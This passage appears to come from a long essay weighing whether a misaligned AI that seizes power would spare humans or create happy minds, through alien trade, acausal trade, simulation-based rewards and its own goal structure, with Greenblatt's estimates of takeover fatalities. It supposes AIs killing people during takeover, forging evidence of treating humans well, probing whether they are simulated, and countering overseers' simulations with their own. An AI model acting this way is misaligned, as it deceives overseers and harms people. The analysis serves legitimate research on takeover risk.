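Suppose 84% of the AI's territory would otherwise have gone to aliens who spend a thousandth of their resources on happy minds. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, the AI then prevents 84,000 times as much optimized welfare as its own tools produce as a byproduct. If only 1% would have gone to such aliens, the ratio is still 1,000. For anyone who expects aliens to care even slightly about welfare, keeping them out could be the AI's largest effect on it. But if the aliens would also have been indifferent, the AI only replaces their byproducts with its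 own, and if they would have created misery on purpose, it is better that the AI got there first.

### Trade at the border

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders. If the border were peaceful, aliens who care about welfare could trade with the AI. In return, it could keep humans alive, hand over stored scans of human brains for the aliens to run, or run happy minds in its own territory. Matter is hard to move between galaxies, so the aliens would probably offer something else, such as sending useful designs, letting the AI have some disputed galaxies, or making paperclips on their own side of the border.

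By Hanson and colleagues' estimate, the AI might have to store its goods for 200 million to 2 billion years before meeting its first customer. A patient AI might not mind, because storage could take very little material. Suppose a brain scan takes a billion gigabytes and each bit takes a million atoms of carbon (both figures are guesses). Scans of eight billion people would then weigh about 1.3 million tonnes. If the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of selling them, it would break even at a price equal to the mass of an asteroid roughly 10 kilometers across, ignoring the resources needed to make and protect the scans. An AI that discounted the future by even one part in a million per year would not bother, since a payment 200 million years away would be worth essentially nothing to it.

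The AI may have other reasons to preserve people or records of them. It might study its own origins to predict what kinds of aliens evolution produces. Scanning people may also take too many resources at first, so the AI could have to keep some of them alive until the technology improves. By then it might have so much other matter that their atoms would hardly be worth taking. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have reason to spare humanity if it thinks there is a real chance that aliens or their AIs will one day observe it.

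Some people who are otherwise pessimistic support the idea. When Soares warns that AI will kill everyone, he is willing to add that it might sell their brain states to aliens. The people would still die, and a buyer who wanted the copies for research might not care how they felt.

Survival alone would also barely change the balance of welfare. If the AI controls 100,000 small galaxies, each with 100 million Sun-mass stars, the Earth is about one part in three quintillion of its territory by mass. Preserving the Earth and everyone on it would be very good for those people, but the Earth's share is about 30 billion times smaller than the illustrative break-even share. To reach that share, aliens would have to buy happy minds that used the resources of 100,000 stars. If they instead bought scans and ran them at home, the welfare would be outside the AI's territory, as before.

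Aliens seem to have little reason to buy happy minds on that scale. Suppose matter in the AI's region and matter in the aliens' region are equally good for making paperclips and happy minds. If the aliens make a galaxy's worth of paperclips in exchange for a galaxy's worth of happy minds, each side gets what it could have made at home. The trade adds optimized value to the AI's region but removes the same amount from the aliens' region. Both sides gain only if they differ in what they can supply. For example, the AI's region might be rich in energy but poor in metal, or the AI might hold something the aliens can't make, such as the actual people of Earth. The first difference could support trade in happy minds, while the second supports a small trade in humans.

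Aliens could also get concessions through strength. If they and the AI were evenly matched, they could claim about half of what both could reach under the bargaining formula above, then trade some of it for better treatment of the minds in the AI's territory. That territory would then contain optimized value, but the aliens could no longer create happy minds in the space they gave up.

Any of these deals could fail because the aliens cannot check what they are getting. An AI that knows a lot about humans could invent eight billion plausible people, and aliens who had never seen Earth might not be able to tell that they were invented. Happy minds are even harder to verify if the two sides disagree about which minds feel anything. The aliens would also need to keep inspecting these minds, because the AI could turn them off once it had received its side of the trade, and reports from inspectors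 deep inside its territory would take millions of years to arrive.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests sending a message into space now to improve the odds. The message would ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that we would do the same for any AI they create. An AI that expected to meet them would then have a reason to look after us. However, humans could not keep that promise if their own AI had taken over, and the AI might find it easier to forge a record of good treatment than to provide it. Aliens might still follow such a rule for other reasons, for example because they think an AI that betrayed its creators is likely to betray its neighbors. They would then be rewarding evidence of trustworthiness, which the AI might be able to supply with just a small, well-kept human settlement near the border.

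## The view that trade with unreachable agents would supply it

Some writers think an indifferent AI might also produce welfare for agents it will never meet, such as civilizations so far away that their light will never reach it, or humans in other quantum branches, where history went differently. Unlike aliens at the AI's border, these agents couldn't meet the AI or inspect what they were buying. The only way to deal with them is acausal trade, in which each side acts on its prediction of the other.

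### How agents can trade without contact

Suppose two civilizations will never communicate, but each knows enough physics, biology and game theory to make good guesses about the other. One loves old forests and the other loves old cities, and each wants what it loves to survive everywhere, including places it will never see. The forest lovers could demolish an ancient city for a little building material, and the city lovers could clear an ancient forest for a little farmland. Both would be happier if neither did this. If each spares what the other loves only when it predicts that the other will do the same, each has a reason to spare it.

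Let c be the cost of helping and b the benefit of being helped. Let p be the chance that the other side helps if I help, and q the chance that it helps if I don't. Helping is worthwhile if:

(p − q)·b > c

If helping loses an agent 1 unit of value and being helped gains it 10, helping is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 10 percentage points likelier to help when the agent helps than when it doesn't. A partner that predicts the agent's choice correctly 60% of the time, and helps exactly when it predicts help, gives a difference of 20 points, which is enough. If the partner would help regardless, or would never help, the difference is zero and the agent gains nothing by helping.

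Philosophers disagree about whether to reason like this. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action would cause, and sparing a city does not cause anyone to spare a distant forest. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent also considers what its action is evidence of, and sparing the city may be good evidence that the forest survives. An *updateless* agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. An AI could be very good at engineering and still reject evidential and updateless reasoning.

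### Rewards for AIs in simulations

The most concrete proposal gives an AI a chance of being rewarded directly. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that humanity aligns its AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. When an unaligned AI does take over in one of them, the simulators watch how it treats its humans.

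To earn a reward, the AI has to stop other dangerous AIs from arising and otherwise leave people alone. It also has to change its own goals so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

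An AI that has really taken over the world faces the same choice, because it cannot tell which situation it is in. Sparing humans costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it 10 if the world is one of these simulations. Let s be the probability that it is in such a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should then comply if:

10s > 1 − s

This is true whenever s is more than one in 11, or about 9%. The AI can still conquer the rest of the universe afterwards, and as it does, it will become more confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much of it. But by then it will have made itself unable to harm humans.

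An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips should decide by the total number of planets offered, even if the simulators can raise s by running more simulations. Let P be the chance that a civilization like ours aligns its AI, and let R be the number of planets it then gives away. The AI should comply if P·R is greater than 1 − P. If P is 10%, R has to exceed 9. If P is one in a million, R has to be about a million, whether one AI receives all the planets or 100,000 AIs receive 10 each. In the comments under his post, Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations doesn't matter to such an AI. He would still run many because the first AI to take over may think more like a person, who would worry about the odds of being in a simulation.

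The AI may lose more from delaying its expansion than from giving up the planet, since if it ignored people's needs, it could turn the whole Earth into factories for spacecraft. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are also expanding, he thinks the AI could lose up to one part in 100 million per year of delay. He expects that enough people would want to save their friends and families for a successful civilization to offer that much in trade. The delay might also be shorter, since the AI may need to think before it launches anything, and it could build its factories on Mars.

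One part in 100 million happens to equal the break-even share in the earlier illustrative numbers. But resources lost through delay drift out of reach or go to aliens instead of making anyone happy. The AI could therefore give up a share that large without adding any optimized value to its region.

Matolcsi would give the AI 10 planets if it left humanity alone, with deductions for anyone it killed while taking over. He would give 2 if it only kept some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran scans of their brains. The AI could earn another 10 by improving Earth in ways that both he and its inhabitants accepted. He offers nothing for creating new happy minds, and says his utilitarian side isn't interested in the deal.

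To get one planet's worth of happy minds in the AI's world, a successful civilization has to give up at least (1 − P)/P planets of its own. It gives them up with probability P, so its expected loss is at least 1 − P planets. The AI's world is real with probability 1 − P, so the expected gain is 1 − P planets. People can therefore at best break even if they value a happy mind equally wherever it is. The trade makes sense for people who want something that exists only in the AI's world, such as the particular people who live there.

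Matolcsi hopes for a much better bargain if the AI has only limited goals, such as surviving, protecting its reward signal or finishing some large but finite task. He would then ask it to build a successor that shares human values and hand over power, keeping some protection for itself. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it did this, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate.

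Suppose such an AI thinks that handing over power in the real world would reduce its chance of survival by one percentage point. Handing over power is then better than merely sparing humans if 0.5s > 0.01(1 − s), or s is above about 2%. If it did, nearly the whole endowment would go to a successor that cares about welfare, and the amount of optimized value could be enormous. The earlier reward maximizer, which needs only a small device and good security, might well accept. But Matolcsi acknowledges that it might prefer to keep the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy succeed, and he doesn't know which it would choose.

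In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq argues that any AI could respond by running simulations of its own. Suppose humans have a one-in-a-million chance of success and would run a million simulations if they succeeded, so the expected number of human-run simulations is one. A victorious AI could run 100 simulations, using little compute, in which young AIs do whatever they like. Its younger self could then be about 99% sure that no human was watching. This works if the AI only counts simulations. If it counts planets, its later self would have to offer more real planets than the humans do, and a paperclip maximizer would not give up more than one planet to gain one.

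Habryka, commenting on the same post, considers the simulations a distraction. He thinks humans could probably buy a planet through ordinary acausal trade, and that fooling a young superintelligence would invite retaliation from older ones.

### Cooperation between similar reasoners

An agent may have reason to help distant strangers even if nobody is simulating it or offering it a reward. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) develops this idea from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each receive a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D". Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. If everyone chooses D, each person gets $5, and if everyone chooses C, each gets $38. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by choosing D than by choosing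 C.

However, the letter also tells the players that they all think in similar ways, so my choosing C is evidence that the others will too. Suppose it raises the probability I assign to each of the other 19 people choosing C by r. I can then expect 38r more dollars from them, so I should choose C if r is greater than 5/38, or about 13%. Hofstadter calls this *superrationality*.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a universe so large that many agents with different goals face similar choices and think about them in similar ways. In his example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where hardly any is left. It can do 1 unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, someone who loves art has plenty of it, but her world contains many suffering beings she could easily help.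 If the first agent helps the art lovers, it becomes more likely that agents like her relieve suffering. If she can do 100 units of good by the first agent's standards while giving up 1 unit by her own, a correlation of just over 1% between their choices is enough to make helping the art lovers worthwhile for the first agent.

Oesterheld argues that an agent should help even those who can do nothing for it, because it may itself be unable to do anything for others who could help it. *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a pre-publication discussion of his paper, adds that nobody has to check whether the others cooperated. For example, two copies of one person facing the same choice only need to know beforehand that they reason alike. In the fullest version of this trade, every participant pursues a weighted sum of all the participants' goals, with the weights set so that everyone gains equally.

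A paperclip maximizer might join such a trade if it cared about paperclips in distant places, believed its choice was correlated with the choices of agents who care about welfare, and knew what those agents wanted. As with trade at a border, the AI would fill its region with happy minds only if that region was better suited to them than to paperclips. The more obvious bargains are favors that take few resources, such as designing sentient tools to suffer less, and these would improve only the byproducts of making paperclips.

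It is an open question whether an AI's choices would be correlated with those of humans or evolved aliens. This research is now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of it lists later work on that question and on whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs. The center no longer prioritizes this research.

Distant civilizations might also settle on general rules. *Acausal normalcy* argues that they could agree on norms against harming outsiders, and refuse some trades to support those norms. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful civilizations could influence a region they don't control by giving rewards elsewhere that depend on how they expect the region's inhabitants to act. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines his assumptions that such civilizations exist and have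 coherent norms. Rules about suffering might lead an AI to treat its tools better, but a more demanding rule would be needed for it to create happy minds.

### Building an AI for distant agents to influence

Developers who doubted that they could give an AI good values might instead give it a simpler goal that made it useful to somebody with better values. Bostrom (2014) discusses several ways to do this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. As a fallback, developers would have the AI follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them had values fairly close to ours.

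In the original version, the AI copies whatever physical structures it believes alien AIs would build. It can't know these exactly, so it needs a standard of similarity. Bostrom points out that a large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rank the cylinder as closer. In another version, the AI predicts which program an alien AI would send in reply to a message describing our AI and asking for help, then runs that program. The AI therefore needs a way to identify alien AIs in its model of the world. Even then, the alien AI might send a program that served only the alien AI.

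Bostrom's main proposal is to give the AI a *porous value*, which depends on what happens across a huge volume of space but can be satisfied using hardly any of it. For example, the AI might want every region to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't put files in regions it will never reach, but the AIs there can do so using almost none of their resources. In return, it would let them influence how it used its own resources. Few natural bargains between a paperclip maximizer and distant altruists would give each side something it wants that the other can supply with far fewer resources.

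He suggests combining the cookie goal with whatever other goal the AI has. If U₁ is the value of its other goal, such as the number of paperclips, and U₂ is the share of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie, its total utility is roughly:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

The number γ sets how much the cookies matter. In an example where γ is 0.1 and the AI can reach 100 billion galaxies, persuading another 1% of alien AIs to make cookies multiplies its utility by 1.001. It should therefore be willing to give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 100 million. (Bostrom's figure is a billion, which seems ten times too high for his own formula.) Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of this amount, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that such values have 1% of the influence within that group. This would leave 100 galaxies to benefit humans, or 1,000 with Bostrom's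 figure.

A hundred galaxies is one billionth of the AI's territory. If humans' allies used them all for minds built to be happy, these minds would have a tenth as much welfare as the AI's tools in the earlier illustrative case. With Bostrom's figure, the two amounts would be equal. No evidence supports any of the percentages, but the calculation suggests that a small, very indirect influence could matter.

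The trade could go wrong in several ways. Alien AIs might copy themselves many times to get more votes, so Bostrom counts only AIs that arose independently. The alien AIs also have to guess which file our AI wants, so the choice should be obvious to a superintelligence but not to a civilization like ours, which could make the file but offer little in return. If many AIs elsewhere also want cookies, ours may expect to get its file anyway and give nothing for it. Bostrom suggests counting only files made specifically to trade with our AI, though this is hard to define precisely. Most importantly, the plan works only if developers install the cookie goal before the AI takes over, so it gives no reason to expect value from an AI that becomes indifferent by accident.

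In the 2018 thread on which AIs would be good successors, Christiano considered handing control to a simulated civilization. People would simulate evolution repeatedly until it produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show it the real world and let it take over. They would do this only if that civilization, in our position, would have done the same for another. If they thought there was a 30% chance that it would, they might hand over control with 30% probability. People who reason this way make it more likely that similar civilizations elsewhere do so too, and some of those may hand control to beings like us.

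Another participant objected that the simulated civilization would have to judge a third one in the same way, by simulating it. We could never have the resources to simulate all this in full, so we would have to predict what an alien society would do, and we know little about alien societies. Christiano replied that we could rerun the simulation under many conditions and fake the results of resource-intensive experiments. Simulating a person who believes she has seen the result of a huge computation takes about as much computing power as simulating her brain. He admitted that the strategy as a whole was implausible.

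*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that Christiano sees a complicated relationship between whether an AI would be morally desirable and whether it deserves our concern. A civilization that passed his test might still care little about happiness. Its own region would then contain little optimized value, and the benefit would come from regions that other civilizations gave away. An indifferent AI that seized power would not even have passed the test.

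### How much an indifferent AI would give up

Soares argues that clever decision theory does not make an agent generous. An AI that reasons in an evidential or updateless way keeps a bargain only if that gets it more paperclips. If its partner were a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the AI would take the benefit and give nothing back. He thinks people who release an AI and hope it will share the universe are much like the rock. Since they can't tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one, they would release either, so p equals q in the earlier formula. If they understood its mind well enough to tell, they could probably have built an AI with good values instead.

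This seems to rule out most bargains between an AI and the people who release it. Matolcsi accepts several of Soares's points, including that simulations run with present technology would fool nobody and that humans can't get half the universe by offering less than half. But the simulators in his proposal live in worlds where alignment succeeded, watch what each AI does before rewarding it, and offer more planets than they ask for. Soares's argument therefore doesn't rule out this trade, and in the comments he mainly discussed its rate of exchange.

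Soares worries that P may be extremely small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only mean that she doesn't know how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, humans may fail in nearly every branch of history that starts from today. Soares calculates that if our survival depended on 75 fair coin flips all landing the right way, a chance of about one in 38 sextillion, the survivors could give up their whole universe and get back only about one star in exchange.

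Matolcsi replies that the successful civilization need not have split off from ours today. It could have split off 200 years ago, or be a similar civilization that had similar doubts about AI and thought of the same trade. Soares answers that more distant relatives also have more failed civilizations to rescue. He says the people most like us are nearly all dead, and he writes in the comments under Matolcsi's post that evolved life in general has a vast number of "fools to pay for". Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of successful to failed worlds matters, as long as the people in them are similar enough to care about one another.

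Greenblatt is more optimistic because he counts all evolved life. His naive guess is that evolved life controls half of all resources, and he thinks even a thousandth would be enough to prevent the worst slaughter, since AIs might spare people in exchange for about one part in 100 million of expected resources. Counting all evolved life seems more reasonable than counting only branches that split off in the last few years, but it makes the trade depend on aliens caring about species they have never met.

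Rich civilizations may also have better uses for their resources. Soares guesses that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people have more fun together. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree, since a tiny faction could trade for a few planets by itself. He finds it odd to warn people that AI will kill their children and then decline to spend a billionth of the future's resources to save them.

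Matolcsi admits that he might feel differently once he was safe. After a million years, rescuing people in another branch might look like a waste of 10 planets, so he wants to commit himself now. Wei Dai replied in the comments that nothing we can do today would bind our successors. He compared this to a child who promises to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, a promise the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai doubted that this comparison holds for far-future utilitarians, because people today run out of useful things to buy, but to someone who wants as many happy minds as possible, the last planet is worth as much as the first.

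Dai is right that a promise made today is weak evidence, but uncertainty about compensation doesn't rule out the trade. If there is only a 1% chance that our successors will compensate the AI, those who do have to offer 100 times as much. For P of one in a million, the compensation for sparing Earth rises from a million planets to 100 million, which is still a tiny part of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. Greenblatt thinks a commitment is unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. Another commenter notes that the young AI won't know what our successors will decide either.

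### What could stop the trade

A young AI might be too bad at prediction for this kind of trade to work. It has to guess who might be simulating it and what they want, and it has never had contact with anyone outside its world. Matolcsi compares this to training, where an AI learns to predict which answers people will reward. But in training it gets feedback, and here it gets none until it is too late. Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for filling the universe with corkscrews. If the AI considered both kinds of simulator equally likely, their offers would cancel out. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants have a special reason to simulate Earth, and hopes that an AI will treat his post as evidence of what they would want.

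An older AI could make much better predictions, but it would also have better evidence that its world was real. If it cares only about the world it now believes it is in, it will stop cooperating, which is why Matolcsi wants it to change its goals early. An updateless AI could wait, since it would still follow a policy that had looked good in advance. But waiting would save no one if the AI had already killed everybody to secure its takeover, and Matolcsi expects it might accept heavy casualties if that made victory more likely.

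In trades without simulations, the successful civilization also has to predict what the AI wants. If one unaligned AI makes paperclips and another makes gold obelisks, a civilization that has never seen either may provide the wrong goods. Simulators avoid this problem because they can observe the AI and then ask it what it wants. They might still refuse to trade if its goal were so horrible that giving it 10 planets would be an atrocity.

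Some AIs would not trade with unreachable agents. Bostrom notes that a paperclip maximizer might care only about paperclips it has made itself, and might dismiss far-fetched ideas about simulations. Distant paperclips would be worth nothing to such an AI, so b would be zero in the earlier formula and better prediction would not help. An AI that used only causal decision theory would also refuse to trade with agents it could not affect. It might still comply with Matolcsi's rules if it thought it was in a simulation, because its behavior would then cause the simulators to reward it.

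The trade could also succeed without supplying any optimized value, depending on whom the distant agents want to help. Agents who care about particular people will trade only for those people's survival, and agents who want as many happy minds as possible will usually need fewer resources to make them at home.

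## Whether a slight concern would receive any resources

An AI that cares about welfare a billionth as much as it cares about paperclips might spend a billionth of the cosmic endowment on welfare, or it might spend nothing. This is the first point of disagreement between the views, and the answer depends more on how the AI's goals combine than on how much it cares about welfare.

### Two goals and one endowment

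Suppose an AI wants both paperclips and happy minds. It spends a share f of the endowment on happy minds and the rest on paperclips. Let k be the weight it gives happy minds, so that k = 0.1 means it values an endowment full of them a ninth as much as one full of paperclips. With linear returns in both goals, its total utility is:

k·f + (1 − k)·(1 − f)

If the AI gives happy minds a weight of k and paperclips a weight of 1 − k, each unit of resources it moves from paperclips to happy minds gains it k and loses it 1 − k. It should therefore move resources only if k is more than one half, and then it should move all of them. Happy minds would get nothing at a weight of one billionth, or even at 0.49.

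With logarithmic returns, doubling the amount of something is always worth the same, however much of it the AI already has. The utility becomes:

k·ln(f) + (1 − k)·ln(1 − f)

The AI does best when the last unit of resources adds as much value in either use, which means k/f = (1 − k)/(1 − f), or f = k. A weight of one billionth now gives a share of one billionth, which is a tenth of the illustrative break-even share, provided the AI uses it all for minds built to be happy.

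The two goals can also have different kinds of returns. If only happy minds have logarithmic returns, the AI makes them until the next one is worth less than the paperclips it displaces, and that point stays where it is as the AI grows richer. An AI that reaches it at one star's worth of resources will spend one star's worth whether it rules a single galaxy or 4 billion. (Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 estimate, which *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses, puts about 4 billion galaxies within reach.)

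The reverse case is much better for welfare. Suppose the AI's utility is ln(P) + W/1,000,000, where P is the number of galaxies it devotes to paperclips and W is the number it devotes to happy minds. It devotes only a million galaxies to paperclips, because beyond that point another galaxy of happy minds is worth more to it than another galaxy of paperclips. The other 99.975% of the endowment goes to happy minds.

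| | Happy minds have linear returns | Happy minds have logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclips have linear returns** | Nothing, unless happy minds are the stronger goal | A fixed amount, however large the endowment |
| **Paperclips have logarithmic returns** | Everything beyond a fixed amount for paperclips | A share equal to their weight |

Forethought expects something like the bottom left case among people. Great wealth might shift their spending toward the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Groups could divide the universe on the same principle. If people with common-sense values took the Milky Way and left every other galaxy to total utilitarians, both would get nearly all they wanted.

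It would take some luck for an AI's other goals to leave any resources for a slight concern for welfare. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that if training gives an AI a hundred messy goals, probably at least one of them can always be served a little better with a little more energy. Such a goal would use whatever the others left over. Welfare would get the remainder only if it were the strongest of the goals that could always use more energy.

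The logarithmic model also overstates what very weak goals would receive. It makes the first unit of anything infinitely valuable, so every goal gets something. A more realistic version replaces ln(W) with ln(1 + W), and ln(P) with ln(1 + P), which gives the first galaxy a finite value. Suppose the AI has 4 billion galaxies and gives paperclips a weight of 1. If it gives happy minds a weight of one billionth, it devotes about three galaxies to them. If that weight is one ten-billionth, it devotes none, because the first galaxy of happy minds is worth less to the AI than the last galaxy of paperclips.

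### Coalitions and constraints

An AI's mind might work more like a coalition instead of adding up its goals in this way. Each part would control resources in proportion to its weight, so a kind part with a billionth of the weight would control a billionth of the resources, even if every part had linear returns. The parts would reach the same division by maximizing a weighted product of their gains, f^k·(1 − f)^(1 − k), which is a standard solution in bargaining theory. The logarithm of that product is the utility function of the logarithmic AI above.

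It is unclear whether a coalition of motivations within an AI would last. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks an AI that reasons about its own goals has about a 50% chance of ending up effectively maximizing its top motivation. He suspects that pressure toward stable goals may favor a single dominant motivation rather than several that share power. A motivation with a billionth of the weight would have little power to prevent this.

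An AI might also have constraints that it keeps when doing so takes few resources. For example, it might refuse to kill people unless sparing them used more than some small fraction of its resources. A reader's comment on the Redwood version of the notes shows how a similar pattern can arise without an explicit rule. In the comment's example, an AI loses 1 unit of utility for each living person it kills, gains 10 units from each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as it gains from using 8 million stars, so it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But it wouldn't give the survivors any extra stars, because it would get 990 fewer units from each one than if it used the star itself.

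An AI with linear returns on stars can still spend something on people, because the number of living people is fixed and its concern for them needs no more resources once it has spared them all. A wish to create happy minds has no such limit. Every star could be used for either happy minds or paperclips, and an AI that cares more about paperclips would choose them each time. A slight concern is therefore most likely to receive resources if satisfying it doesn't require creating new minds.

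### Gifts and sales

Yudkowsky's essay argues against people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

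An AI that would never make such a gift might still trade resources for paperclips. If it gives up the resources for 1,000 paperclips and gets 1,001 paperclips in return, it is better off, no matter how many it already has. A concern too weak to produce a gift can also reduce the compensation the AI needs. With linear returns and k = 0.4, each unit of resources spent on happy minds loses the AI 0.6 and gains it 0.4, so it needs compensation for only a third of the paperclips it gives up. With k at one billionth, it needs compensation for nearly all of them.

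The buyer still needs something to pay with. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't pay $77 for a cookie, even one he values at more than $77, if he can get the same cookie for less elsewhere. People sometimes answer with the law of comparative advantage, which assumes that both trading countries will go on existing. Given that assumption, both can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country gets the same food for 25 hours of work instead of 26, and the other for 45 instead of 50. The law doesn't show that a trading partner's labor is worth more than the land the partner lives on. For example, it was not always profitable to keep feeding horses after cars replaced them.

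This seems right about people on Earth, since an AI could presumably get more out of our sunlight than we could offer for it. It applies less to distant civilizations, whose resources the AI can't simply take, but a deal worth making with them would be hard to find. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers mutually beneficial trade much less likely between groups with linear preferences. The exception is a good that satisfies both groups at once. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise, but few things are efficient ways to make both paperclips and happiness.

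### Greenblatt's estimates

In notes from 2025, Greenblatt considers how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. Keeping existing people alive would take an AI far fewer resources than filling galaxies with happy minds. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

He thinks an AI with no motive to spare people, whether its own or supplied by someone else, would kill everyone, probably as a byproduct of industrial growth. It might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Preventing these deaths would require very few resources. Sheltering people while the AI built would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the AI's eventual resources. If it scanned people's brains and kept them only as digital minds, the loss might be closer to one trillionth.

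These figures fit Ord's estimate, which Matolcsi used, that a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Greenblatt says in the comments that leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would probably take less than an extra year. For a patient AI, nearly all of the loss comes from this initial delay, and giving people a whole star later would add very little.

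He puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%. This includes motivation from trade, with aliens the AI might meet or with agents it can never reach, and when a commenter asked how much of his estimate came from each source, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for three reasons:

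- The AI may be impatient. If a month's delay loses it much more than a millionth of what it values, a tiny concern won't justify waiting. An AI that discounted the future at 5% a year, like some human investors, would lose about 0.4% in a month. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from humans.
- Several AIs may be in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down, in which any AI that protected people would lose a substantial part of its eventual share.
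- The AI may never get around to it. People and organizations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when acting would be cheap, and an otherwise capable AI might be too.

That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation (defined as more than one part in a thousand), which would probably override the obstacles. After adjusting for this, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

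An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them, perhaps because humans figured so heavily in its training. He thinks this adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Killing people might also help an AI win or keep power. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Altogether, he estimates a 25% chance that a takeover would cause extinction, and expects it to kill half of all people on average.

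He later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at about 75%, but only if the AIs care about trade with unreachable agents and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people, or does something about as bad to them, to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%, and said that much of the change came from his uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

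The reader on Redwood's site put the probability of even a little concern, from any source, at 10–15% at most. He gave 1% to preferences from training, because he thinks developers who could make an AI care about actual humans would also have prevented the takeover. He gave another 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

Even Greenblatt's higher numbers provide little information about optimized value, because his "large" motivation measures the most an AI would be *willing* to give up for human survival. If survival requires a billionth of its resources, an AI willing to give up a thousandth will use the billionth and keep the rest. It would use the full thousandth only if it cared about something that more resources would always improve.

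### Slight caring and slight spending

One commenter accused Greenblatt of a fallacy and argued that he has the default backwards. In the commenter's view, an AI that cares slightly about something will devote no resources to it unless some special feature makes the AI spread its resources around. Suppose that preserving the Earth now means losing one galaxy later. That may be only a billionth of the total, but the galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and an AI would have many uses for them. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Even if he likes some variety, he may be satisfied with his five favorite fruits.

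Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the peach lover's attitude to apples a slight *preference*, and he agrees that the size of the universe can swamp a preference like that. He also agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor the people already using it. But he says humans aren't like that, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

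This answer avoids the fallacy, but it turns the 85% into an estimate that the AI's motives have a particular structure, or that somebody will pay it. Evidence that an AI cares a little in the ordinary sense doesn't establish either. Another commenter raised a similar objection. He could imagine an AI that sets aside a fraction of its wealth for people, but he could equally imagine one that wants to do this for so many other things that people are left out, or one that looks for the best use of each block of resources and never concludes that it is people. He gave niceness at most about a 25% chance of saving us and said his own estimate was much lower.

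A third objected that spending a fixed fraction, however large the total, is a human failure to grasp big numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same failing would be worse at many other things. This seems too strong, because an AI that wanted as many happy minds as possible would be wrong to ignore how many its money could buy, but an AI can refuse to kill the people in front of it without misjudging any numbers.

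### Survival without power

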